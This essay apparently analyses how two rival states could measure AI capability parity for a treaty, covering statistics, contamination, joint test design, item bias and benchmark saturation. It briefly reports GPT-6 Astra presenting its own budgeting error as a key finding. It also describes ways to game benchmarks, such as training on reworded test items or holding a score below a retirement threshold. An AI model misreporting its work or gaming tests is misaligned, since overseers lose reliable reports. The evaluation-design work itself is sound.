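CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 ± 28 and GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, at 749 ± 46. The difference is 51 points. If the two errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the margin of error for the difference is √(28² + 46²), or about 54 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from −3 to 105 points, which is compatible with both a tie and a 100-point lead for the Chinese model.

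Declaring parity whenever a test finds no statistically significant difference would make parity easier to establish with a less precise test. Under this rule, two models are at parity if the interval for the gap between them includes zero, as it does for DeepSeek's model and GPT-5.4 mini. Margins of error shrink roughly with the square root of the number of items, so cutting the test to a quarter of its length would double the margin to ±108. A measured gap of 100 points would then count as parity. A leader could therefore avoid any obligation to slow down by insisting on a short test.

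Statisticians have a better method called equivalence testing. Drug regulators use it to check that a generic medicine reaches the bloodstream in about the same amount as the original. The tester presumes a difference and requires evidence that it is small, rather than presuming equality until the data disprove it. The two parties first agree on the band of differences that counts as parity, and the tester declares parity only if the whole confidence interval lies inside it. A short test fails this requirement because its interval is too wide.

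With a band of ±100 points, the verdict on these two models depends on the level of confidence:

| Confidence level | Interval for DeepSeek's lead | Verdict if parity means "no significant difference" | Verdict of an equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | −3 to 105 | Parity | Parity not shown |
| 90% | 6 to 96 | No parity | Parity |

The two rules give opposite answers in both rows. At 90% confidence, DeepSeek's model is detectably better, but by less than the 100 points the band allows. At 95%, the scores don't establish that it is better or that its lead is under 100 points. Statisticians usually choose the 90% interval for equivalence tests because it leaves a 5% risk of error at each end of the band. The treaty would have to specify the confidence level, because otherwise a government that disliked the result could call for a different level.

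If the leader must slow down until a test shows parity, equivalence testing shifts the incentive to make the test noisy from the leader to the follower, which gains from a test too imprecise to show anything. A rule with three outcomes would deal with this better. A confidence interval wholly inside the band would mean parity, one wholly outside it would mean a breach, and one that crosses the edge would mean more testing. GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro, 460 ± 40, would be a clear breach of a 100-point band. At 95% confidence, DeepSeek's lead over GPT-5.4 mini would need more testing. About a quarter more items would be enough to show parity if the estimated lead stayed at 51. The parties should fix the size of the extra batch beforehand, so that neither can stop testing when the result favours it.

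Assuming independent errors probably overstates the uncertainty here. When two models attempt the same items, an unusually hard selection lowers both scores, and comparing the models item by item cancels much of that effect. This is one reason to require complete results. GPT-5.4 mini has no score for abstract reasoning because of a technical problem, which may help explain its wide margin. A state should not be able to skip a domain in which it expects to do badly and let the statistical model fill the gap.

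The margins of error also leave out errors that come from the choice of benchmarks. On Epoch AI's index, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini are level, with 149.2 and 149.3 points. CAISI's confidence interval covers only chance variation within its own set of benchmarks, and Epoch used a different set. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST publication by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), shows how explicit statistical models can split the variation in scores into its sources and estimate how hard each item is. Negotiators could use such a breakdown to decide whether to pay for more items or more runs, but they would still have to decide which abilities belong in the test. CAISI seems aware of the problem. Under its draft guidance, according to ExecutiveGov, evaluators should report their uncertainty and avoid stretching results beyond what a benchmark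 was meant to cover.

Some of the variation between runs is part of what the test should measure. A model that solves a task half the time has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in four runs, but only a 6% chance of solving it every time. Mercor (2026), a company that sells evaluations and training data to AI developers, scored models both ways on a benchmark of professional work. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, solving 56.3% of tasks in all four runs, but some other models solved more tasks at least once. The right rule depends on the use. One success in four runs is nearly as useful as four to a hacker, who can usually try again, but a military planner who relies on a model's advice needs it to be right each time.

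### Equal scores, unequal abilities

Even a flawless statistical rule would establish only that two states' models get equal scores. Epoch AI has tested how well scores predict performance on real jobs by giving models some of its staff's work. In the October 2026 round, six models attempted 11 tasks, including designing graphics, researching data centres and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart explained that each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, and one attempt per task. Epoch's staff judged the output by the standards they apply to colleagues.

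Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of those standards on average, although GPT-6 Astra was 3 points ahead on Epoch's index, or two to three months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models, including the two companies' newer ones named in its title. Those two were at the top of the index, but none of the six met Epoch's standard for its employees.

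There were only eleven tasks, and a single research organisation set and graded them. A lead of 3 points is within the index's usual margin of error, so the two October results may not conflict. Still, under an agreement with a band of 2 points on the index and no allowance for error, that lead would have counted as a breach, even though the two models did equally well on real work.

The October failures suggest what ordinary benchmarks miss. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, described an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was studying too small a budget, so 22% of runs produced no answer. Astra then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models. Benchmarks rarely test for this kind of mistake because their problems are usually already defined and have answers that are easy to check. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic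 value” benchmarks tell us?*, made a similar point about three benchmarks of paid digital work. They expected higher scores to accompany greater usefulness, but considered the tasks too self-contained to show that AI could take over whole jobs.

Mantell and Stewart reported that in Epoch's October test the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks, which the best closed models did well. Since the leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight, China could reach parity on a benchmark while remaining well behind in practical work.

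A near-tie may also disappear when the test items change. On the public version of GDPval, a benchmark of office and professional tasks, four models from Anthropic, xAI and Google scored between 84.5% and 86.0%. On Mercor's private, extended version, the same four scored between 57.8% and 62.9%. A fifth model, Claude Fable 5, had the lowest score of the five on the public version and the highest on Mercor's.

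Rival governments can't simply replace benchmarks with real work, because the tasks that best resemble real jobs need human judgement to grade, and neither government would leave that judgement to the other's staff. An automatic scoring rule is much easier for both to check, but it limits the test to problems with clear answers. A sensible compromise would be to base the formal finding on automatic scores and have a joint panel periodically grade a small set of real tasks. If the two kinds of result diverged widely, the parties would know that their benchmark needed revising.

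### Equal models, unequal numbers

A capability score also doesn't reflect how many copies of a model a state can run, which Aarne and Petrie identified as a separate source of advantage. On some tasks, running more copies can make up for lower ability. A model that breaks into a network in one attempt out of ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, assuming the attempts are independent. The state with more chips can therefore carry out more successful attacks than its rival with an equal or even slightly worse model.

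Epoch AI estimated in October that the computing capacity under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. It also expected export controls to hold back the Chinese chipmaker Huawei's efforts to scale up through 2030. Efficient models would offset some of China's disadvantage, because a state that halves the cost of a task can do it twice as often with the same budget. In CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark.

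Extra copies are worth less when the work is hard to divide. A thousand agents can search a thousand programs for flaws at once, but they can't run a series of experiments at once if each depends on the result of the last. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a study of how far AI research can be divided in this way, a question Epoch considers critical and neglected. Until someone answers it, negotiators can't convert a tenfold advantage in chips into points on a capability scale. They could limit computing capacity separately, but that would require counting chips, and avoiding that was much of the appeal of defining parity by test results.

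### One number or several limits

The rule described so far produces a single composite score. The two states could instead set a separate limit for each ability they fear, such as hacking, biological design and AI research.

The best argument for a composite is that nobody can list every dangerous ability in advance. A state that fears general technological superiority wants a measure of general ability, and a rule covering three domains would encourage its rival to pull ahead in a fourth. A composite also draws on more items, so its margins of error are narrower. Epoch publishes a cyber version of its index, on which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 in October and the best American models scored 171. But Mantell and Stewart warned that some of the scores come from only a few tests. Each additional limit also adds another chance of a false alarm. If each of four tests wrongly shows a breach 5%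 of the time, and their errors are independent, at least one will do so in 19% of rounds.

However, a composite score lets strength in one domain hide weakness in another. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra's strength in mathematics put it 2 points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, even though it was 3 points behind in software engineering. This hardly matters between companies, but one state's lead in hacking is still dangerous to a rival that leads in mathematics. A state could even deliberately let its model's mathematics slip to appear equal overall while keeping its lead in hacking. Gupta and Reddie criticised American export policy for relying on a single proxy, computing power, and warned that people learn to game any measure that becomes a target. A composite score would be a better proxy than computing power but would have the same weakness.

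Setting a separate limit for each domain would also end the argument over weights. If the gap is within the band in every domain, the average gap is within the band under any weighting, so neither side can gain by changing the weights. But this rule is much stricter. With a band of 10 percentage points, Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro would pass on the five-domain average but fail in cyber, software engineering and abstract reasoning.

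The three feared abilities also need different kinds of limit. The case for a separate gap rule is strongest for AI research, where a lead is most likely to grow by itself. In October, Epoch AI judged that AI could not yet automate this research, so the two states might still have time to agree on a limit before either had to give up much. A gap rule suits cyber ability too, although each government would have to let its rival learn roughly how good its models are at breaking into networks.

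In biology, by contrast, two states whose models could both design a new pathogen would be at parity, but both would be in more danger than before, from accidents and theft as well as from each other. A shared limit on capability makes more sense there. It would also have to cover more than chatbots, since Epoch AI has catalogued over 1,100 specialised biological models, according to a listing on the Longterm Wiki.

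The most defensible rule would combine a fairly wide band on the composite score, to catch a general lead that nobody foresaw, with narrower bands for cyber and AI research and a ceiling for biology. A result outside any one limit should lead to a second test with new items before either state has to slow down, so that false alarms are rare.

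## How could two rivals write one test that neither can train on?

Every rule for parity assumes that the models have not already seen the test questions. Training on the questions or close copies of them, known as contamination, inflates scores. Testers usually guard against this with held-out questions, which they keep from developers. But if the two states write the questions between them, each will know half the test.

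### How test items get into training data

Developers train models on much of the public internet, which includes many benchmarks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the common ways test items get into training data. A crawler may copy a benchmark's own files, or blog posts and teaching materials that work through its problems. Question-and-answer collections used in later stages of training may contain similar items. Some developers add test items to raise their models' scores.

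Most developers try to filter out such material by searching for sequences of words that also appear in a benchmark. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open-source models, describes a typical filter, which removes documents whose eight-word sequences overlap heavily with those of a benchmark item. The developers found contamination in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of their data, but they acknowledged that their filter cannot find paraphrased or translated items.

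In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3 for tasks equivalent to benchmark items but worded differently. For example, one item in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained a function that did the same job under another name. Using an AI judge to confirm the matches, they found at least one equivalent for every MBPP item and for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a harder programming benchmark. When they tried the filters that leading developers have described, none removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents.

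Spiesberger and colleagues next measured how much such material helps. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in a benchmark and tested it on both halves. On MuSR, a set of long reasoning puzzles, its score rose by about 20 percentage points on both halves. On MBPP, its score rose by 7 points on the half left out of training. Scores on related benchmarks mostly stayed flat, which suggests that the model had learned how to do one particular test. The comparison for MuSR is weak, though, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on the related benchmark. When they reduced the reworded items to four per 10,000 training examples, their estimate of the natural rate, its score on the MuSR items left out of training still rose by 10 to 11 points.

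This is a bigger problem for a parity agreement than ordinary leaks, because a state could keep its promise never to train on the test items and still raise its score by training on thousands of imitations. Keeping the items secret therefore isn't enough if the rival knows exactly what kind of items to expect.

Models can also find answers during the test. In three attempts at a public set of hacking challenges, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a task with an answer it had found online, according to CAISI. Secret items prevent this too, because nobody has posted their solutions.

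### How testers detect contamination

Searching a model's training data could show whether it was trained on the test, but most developers keep that data secret. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model. The order of items in a benchmark file is arbitrary, so a model that assigns a higher probability to the published order than to a shuffled one was probably trained on the file. The method is statistically sound, but it misses paraphrases and items that appeared one at a time in the training data.

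Another method compares a model's scores on original items and on paraphrases of them. A model that has the skill should do about equally well on both, while one that has memorised the originals should do worse on the paraphrases. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, calibrated this method on 74 models that other researchers had trained under known conditions, most of them on test items. Training on the test set in the standard way produced a 19-point gap, after a correction for paraphrases that were harder than the originals, while training on legitimate practice questions produced almost no gap.

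The paraphrase check failed completely on models that had trained on the paraphrases. To catch those models, Xiao and Cheng needed a third set of items, newly written to test the same skills. A treaty would need such items too, because a government that knew about the check could easily train its model to pass it.

Xiao and Cheng also applied the method to 47 public models, with more reassuring results. No model moved more than three places when ranked on paraphrases instead of the original items. Contamination had apparently raised most scores by similar amounts. But these were old models, such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5, whose developers had no treaty to evade. A parity rule also depends on the size of the gap between models, not just their order. In Xiao and Cheng's simulation, the ranking changed noticeably only when half the models gained about 16 points on half the items. That would add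 about 8 points to a model's total score, which would exceed a 5-point parity band.

### Do Chinese models' lower scores on secret tests prove contamination?

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored much lower on CAISI's secret PortBench than on the public SWE-Bench Verified, as a model that had trained on the public test would. So did GLM-5.2 in CAISI's July assessment. But some American models' scores dropped just as much. The last column below shows how many times higher each model's odds of success were on the public test than on PortBench.

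| Model | Country | SWE-Bench Verified (public) | PortBench (secret) | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | US | 81% | 78% | 1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US | 79% | 60% | 2.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 74% | 44% | 3.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | US | 73% | 41% | 3.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | China | 75.3% | 41.7% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 87.1% | 60.7% | 4.4 |

GPT-5.4 mini's score fell 32 points and DeepSeek's fell 30. Measured in odds, which allow for different starting points, Opus 4.8 fell about as far as GLM-5.2. These odds ratios are rough, because PortBench gives partial credit and the latter two models' PortBench scores have standard errors of 4 to 5 points. Still, the size of the fall does not separate Chinese models from American ones. Developers in both countries may have contaminated models, or most models may be worse at rewriting programs than at repairing them.

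A better test would use new, secret repair tasks written to the same specification as SWE-Bench Verified. If DeepSeek's model did as well on those as on the public ones, contamination could not explain its low PortBench score.

The abstract reasoning benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, is even less informative on this point. CAISI reported scores only for the benchmark's semi-private set, so there are no public-set scores to compare them with. DeepSeek's low result may simply mean its model is worse at abstract reasoning.

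"Semi-private", CAISI explained, means that a limited number of outsiders may have seen the tasks. Some exposure is hard to avoid, because testing a closed model usually means sending the tasks to computers that the tester does not control. CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers but reached the American ones through cloud services, so any PortBench tasks that leaked this way would have gone to American companies. Nothing suggests that anyone took advantage of this, but Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask whether anyone had.

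### The FrontierMath affair

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of unpublished problems. On December 20, OpenAI presented its o3 model, which had scored just over 25% on them, according to Fortune (2025). Epoch publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support for the benchmark only after that presentation.

In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch complained in a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians who wrote the test's problems had not known about the funding. Epoch had told contractors to sign confidentiality agreements and not to email about the problems. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply and confirmed that OpenAI could see much of the test, including solutions. OpenAI had made only a verbal promise not to train on this material.

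Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. Epoch was still finalising a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not receive, so nobody outside OpenAI had been able to check the o3 result on held-out problems. Epoch's lead mathematician believed the score was genuine but could not vouch for it.

Other replies to the post pointed out that access to the test items helps a developer even if it never trains on them. The developer can run the test on many small experimental models and keep whichever changes raise the score. A promise not to train on the items would not forbid this, and an outsider would find it very hard to detect.

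Later results don't suggest that OpenAI cheated. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the main problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the held-out problems, whose solutions it lacked. On the hardest tier, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the held-out ones. Epoch considered neither difference statistically significant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale* reports that an earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight of the hardest problems over two runs, five of them held-out. But these checks could easily miss a modest unfair advantage. Only 53 of the main problems were held out, which gives the 10-point difference a margin of error of about 15 points.

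Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and access before they started work. Its *FrontierMath: Open Problems* introduced a newer benchmark with money from a charitable funder, and Epoch also promised every customer the same access to the programs that check solutions. The benchmark consists of problems that no mathematician had solved, so at the start there are no answers to leak. Rivals could not use it to measure parity, because Epoch removes each problem once someone solves it, and other models can then no longer be tested on that problem. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the original FrontierMath.

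Secrecy also hid mistakes, because few people could see the test and find its errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a revision in June 2026, nineteen months after the launch, that corrected or removed 42% of the problems. Rival governments would need to inspect each other's questions before relying on the scores.

### A joint protocol, step by step

Suppose two states, A and B, agree to write a test together. The following procedure is only an illustration, built from standard cryptographic and statistical tools.

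1. The states agree on a specification: how many items each field gets, in which languages, and how to score them. This stops an author from filling its pool with its best subject, although it can still favour its best topics within each subject.
2. Each state secretly writes 1,000 items and publishes a cryptographic hash of each one. A hash is a short string computed from a file. Any change to the file changes the string, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from it. The hashes stop an author from altering its items after learning more about the rival's model. Each item needs some random characters added first, or the rival could guess short items and check the guesses against the hashes. The hashes do not show that the items are any good, or that the author has kept them secret.
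3. Both states freeze the models they will test and publish hashes of the weights. After this, neither can train its model on the items that come up in the draw.
4. A joint lottery selects 200 items from each pool. Each state picks a secret number, publishes a hash of it and then reveals it. If A's number is 312 and B's is 845, they add up to 1,157, and dropping the thousands gives item 157. The states repeat this for each item. Neither can steer the draw, because each has to commit itself before seeing the other's number. The state that reveals second could refuse if it disliked the result, so the treaty should count a refusal as a failed test. The lottery also limits the damage from spying, since a spy who had stolen 100 of the 1,000 items would have seen only about a tenth of those drawn.
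5. A joint panel checks the drawn items against their hashes and replaces any that are faulty. It must finish before anyone sees a score, or each side would find fault with the items its own model failed. The models then take the test under conditions that protect both the items and the weights.
6. The states retire the used items and publish them with the answers. Outside experts can then look for errors and bias, and neither side can reuse an item it knows its model can solve. But publication also gives developers practice material. If the remaining items are too similar, a model could improve on them too, as Olmo 3 did on the unseen half of MuSR. The states could wait to publish until both pools are used up, at the cost of finding errors later.

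The biggest weakness is that each state knows the items it wrote. Before freezing its model, A could train it on all 1,000 of its own items. Suppose this raised the model's score on those items by 20 points, about the gain that Spiesberger and colleagues measured on MuSR. Half the test comes from A's pool, so A's total would rise by 10 points. The two gains would cancel out if B did the same, but if only A did it, the measured gap between them would be wrong by 10 points. A state that wanted to look weak could instead write items that its own model fails.

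Testing each model only on the rival's items would remove this advantage but create a worse problem. Each rival would want to write items the other's model could not solve, and the two models would no longer take the same test.

### When each model does better on its own side's items

Suppose the joint test gives these scores:

| | A's items | B's items | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's model | 80 | 70 | 75 |
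| B's model | 65 | 75 | 70 |
| **A's lead** | **15** | **−5** | **5** |

A leads by 15 points on its own pool and trails by 5 on B's. The average puts A ahead by 5, which looks like a fair compromise but may be badly wrong. Let *L* be A's true lead, *a* the advantage that A's model gets on A's items, and *b* the advantage that B's model gets on B's items. Then:

*L* + *a* = 15 and *L* − *b* = −5

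The table gives two equations for three unknowns, which are A's true lead and the advantage each model gets. If both models get the same advantage, it is 10 points and A's true lead is 5. If only A's model gets an advantage, it is 20 points and B is ahead by 5. If only B's model gets one, A is ahead by 15. With a band of 10 points, the first two cases are parity and the third is a breach, but all three produce the same table.

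A state can gain such an advantage without cheating. The people who write its test items may have studied the same textbooks as the people who choose its training data, and may think the same problems are important. A third pool of items, written by people who work for neither state, would help to show how large each state's advantage is. If A led by 12 points on that pool, then *a* would be 3 and *b* would be 17, and B's items would deserve a closer look.

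As an easier check, the states could give both pools of items to models released before anyone wrote the items, since those models cannot have trained on them. If A's old models also do unusually well on A's items, the likely cause is the choice of topics. If only A's new model does, it more likely trained on the items.

The standard way to find individual biased items is to look for differential item functioning (DIF), which occurs when test-takers of equal ability have different chances of solving an item depending on which group they belong to. Exam boards use this check to find questions that are unfair to, say, girls or boys. In the formula behind CAISI's scale, an item has the same difficulty for every model. An item with DIF has one difficulty for A's models and another for B's. If an item is one unit harder for B's models, a model from B has a 27% chance of solving it when an equally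 able model from A has a 50% chance.

To find items that favour one side, testers match models from the two states by their ability on the rest of the test and compare their success on each item. They remove the items on which matched models differ, estimate ability again and repeat. This works well when most items are fair. It can't settle a dispute over two pools of items that each favour the state that wrote them, because neither pool provides a neutral measure of ability. It also needs many more than one model per country, so both states would have to enter a range of models, including old ones.

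Authors can unknowingly bias a test by how they select its items. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language skills, used models from five developers to help choose its grammar items. The paper raises the concern that this could lower the scores of those developers' other models, which might have the same blind spots. For each developer in turn, it rescored every model on the items that would have qualified without that developer's model. It also warns readers to consider this selection bias when comparing grammar scores.

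The same thing could happen between rivals. An American team might look for hard items by discarding those that DeepSeek's latest model can solve. The remaining items would be concentrated in that model's particular weak spots, even if the team only meant to make the test hard. The leading Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so the team could do this in private, as often as it liked. To do the same with American models, a Chinese team would have to send its draft items to American companies' servers. The specification should therefore ban selecting items by how the rival's models perform, or require both states to use the same mixed panel of models.

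Language is another source of bias. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares the difficulty of the same items in English and in other languages. On MGSM, a set of simple mathematics problems, an average of 48% of items showed significant differential item functioning (DIF). On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, the average was 32%. Swahili had some of the highest rates, but even the least affected languages had rates of 34% on MGSM and 21% on MMLU. Across both benchmarks, switching language changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points on average.

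Two governments could not assume that a test written in English would be equally hard when translated into Chinese. They could give each model every item in both languages and count its better result, since the purpose is to compare what the models can do in any language. Each side's translators would have to check the other's work. Programming tasks and formal proofs contain less ordinary language, so translation should affect their difficulty less.

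### Would writing tests together help a rival build better AI?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers evaluation a harder area for cooperation than verification methods or shared safety protocols. One reason is that techniques for testing a model can also improve it. Telling a model to "think step by step" raised scores on many tasks, and developers have since built the instruction into some products. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives a rival a way to measure its progress towards that ability. Test items can also reveal secrets. A realistic test of attacks on power grids, for example, might show what its author knows about the weaknesses of real grids.

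Publishing every answer would also be risky, because each state would learn which kinds of attack the other's model could not yet carry out. It would be safer to publish only the totals for each field and let the joint panel see the rest.

Some kinds of cooperation are riskier than others. Bucknall and colleagues thought that jointly writing a benchmark posed limited risk of sabotage compared with joint testing, which may require access to the other side's systems. They also expected the risks to be low when the ability being tested isn't sensitive. Sheehan suggested weighing how much a technique improves safety against how much it improves capability, so that one making a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would be worth sharing even with an adversary.

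Mathematics, abstract reasoning and ordinary programming are good candidates for joint pools. Both countries already publish difficult problems in these fields, so a rival would learn little from a few thousand more. But cyber ability and AI research are much more sensitive, and they are where a separate limit on the gap matters most.

For cyber tests, the two states could use software flaws that the manufacturer has already fixed, as the public benchmark ExploitBench does. These reveal no unknown weaknesses, but the fixes are public and people often write about them, so models may have trained on the answers. An undisclosed flaw would avoid that problem, but showing it to the other government would give that government a real weakness to attack. The two states could compromise by planting new flaws in programs written only for the test. These would be less realistic, but neither side's models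 would have trained on them, and neither state could use them against real systems.

AI research tasks pose a similar choice. Items based on published experiments are safe to share but easily end up in training data, while those based on a company's current work could reveal its methods. Small, self-contained research problems invented for the test would avoid both risks, but they would be a weaker measure of whether a model could speed up work in a real laboratory.

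The states should not jointly write biology items that describe steps towards a weapon. A ceiling does not require comparing the two countries' scores, so each could test both countries' models with its own secret items. But either could then accuse the other of a breach without showing the evidence. To limit false accusations, they could require both countries' tests to find a breach before anyone had to act, but a state could then protect its own model by writing a test that misses breaches.

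## What happens when models outgrow the test?

Even a fair and secret test stops distinguishing between models once they can solve nearly all of it. Their scores cluster just below the maximum, which testers call saturation. This is a nuisance for a company choosing a model, but it is worse for a parity agreement, because two unequal models that both score around 98% look equal.

### How an easy test hides a large gap

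In CAISI's ratings, GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 Pro by 460 points, which means its odds of solving any given task are about 14 times as high. The resulting gap in their test scores depends on how hard the items are. The table applies CAISI's formula to tests of 400 equally hard items.

| Weaker model solves | Stronger model solves | Difference in scores (percentage points) | Margin of error on the 460-point gap |
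|---|---|---|---|
| 21% | 79% | 58 | ±59 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 | ±77 |
| 80% | 98% | 18 | ±137 |
| 95% | 99.6% | 4.6 | ±291 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.9 | more than ±600 |

The models are equally far apart in every row. But if the agreement counted a difference of 5 percentage points as parity, the two easiest tests would put them at parity.

The last column depends on item information, a measure of how much one answer reveals about a model's ability. In CAISI's formula it equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the model's chance of solving the item. It peaks at 0.25 when *p* is 50%. At 95% it falls to 0.0475, so testers need about five times as many items to rate the model as precisely. At 99% they need 25 times as many.

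Equivalence testing doesn't prevent the mistake if the states apply it to percentages. On the easiest test, the difference is 0.9 ± 1.0 points, well within a 5-point band, so they would find parity with high confidence. If they used ratings, the margin of error would be wider than the gap, and they would correctly conclude that they need more testing. But adding items of the same difficulty would hardly help.

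In CAISI's July tests, GLM-5.2 averaged 97.3% on three benchmarks of school competition mathematics, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged 97.4%. But on PortBench, a programming benchmark, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Mythos Preview scored 80%. The gap may not be specific to programming, because another leading Chinese model, Kimi K3, did poorly on harder mathematics. In October, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research problems in mathematics, gave five systems ten problems each. GPT-6 Astra solved seven, and a system built on Kimi K3 solved none. The reviewers judged the Kimi K3 system generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then ten months old.

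A cleaner comparison tests the same two models on the same skill. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports average success rates of 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 94% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on short tasks that simulate network attacks. On UK AISI's hardest simulated network, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Part of this gap comes from the length of the attack, since small differences at each step add up.

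Tests can also be too hard. Epoch AI built one from mathematical problems that nobody had solved, and four of the first five models scored zero. Two of those four, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, got the same score even though they are almost 4 points apart on Epoch AI's general index, a gap of about three months of progress. A parity test therefore needs items that the follower has some chance of solving and the leader might still fail.

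### How quickly tests wear out

Models took 14 months to solve nearly all of Tier 4, the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The best score at its launch in July 2025 was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI recorded 13% for GPT-5 Pro, released that October, and 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro the following March. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, solving all but one of the 41 private problems.

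Changes to the test account for some of that rise. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that Epoch raised the limit on how much text a model could process per problem tenfold in November 2025, because models kept reaching it. The June 2026 revision corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed seven. If Epoch had marked right answers wrong on all 19, a perfect model would have scored 62% on the original version.

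The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent completes a real freelance project at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The odds of success rose 27-fold in 13 months, equivalent to about 575 points on CAISI's scale, or 44 a month. CAISI's figures for spring 2026 implied nearly 60 a month.

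Models beat UK AISI's simulated networks even faster. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over The Last Ones, a small, weakly defended network. A later version of the model also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The institute then built harder networks, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On December 1, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models, with their safeguards switched off, had solved it in every completed run.

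Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* that experts had spent five months building Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that the institute had expected the test to hold "for a lot longer". Nobody was defending the network, so the result doesn't show that the models could break into any company. But Zero Energy was already obsolete for ranking the best models when it was first used on them.

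At CAISI's rate of nearly 60 points a month, if today's best model solves an item half the time, the best model in six months would solve it 88% of the time, and the best model in a year would solve it 98% of the time. Treaties change much more slowly. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 did not enter into force until 1990, after the United States and the Soviet Union had renegotiated how to verify it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for updating its list of controlled chemicals without members ratifying each change, but the listing of Novichok agents still took effect 27 months after the Novichok poisoning in Salisbury in March 2018. If every new set of test items needed a treaty amendment, the states would spend most of their time using tests that no longer worked.

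### When to retire a test

The simplest remedy is a rule in the agreement that retires a test when the best score passes a threshold, such as 80%. Such a rule could go wrong in three ways.

Faulty items can keep scores below the threshold even after models have outgrown the test. Models might never have scored 80% on the original FrontierMath Tier 4, however good they became. The parties should therefore also check whether the best models all fail the same items, and whether those items are faulty.

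A score also depends on the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% on unfamiliar puzzle games with the organisation's standard software, which lets it carry forward notes, and 99.9% with software that preserves more of its earlier reasoning. Only the standard setup leaves much room to measure further progress. The rule would have to specify which setup to use, and it would be safer to use the higher score as the trigger.

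The third problem is deliberate manipulation by the leader. Under a gap rule that uses percentages, saturation helps the leader because it makes a large lead count as parity. If only high scores can retire a test, the leader can keep an old one in use by holding its model's score to 79%. Retiring tests on fixed dates removes that option. The dates would have to be close together, perhaps six months apart, and the states would sometimes discard a test that still worked.

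### Linking a new test to the old one

If a model scores 90% on the old test and 60% on a harder new one, those two scores don't show whether it has improved. Exam boards handle this with test equating. They reuse some items from one test in the next, and these "anchor items" connect the two scales.

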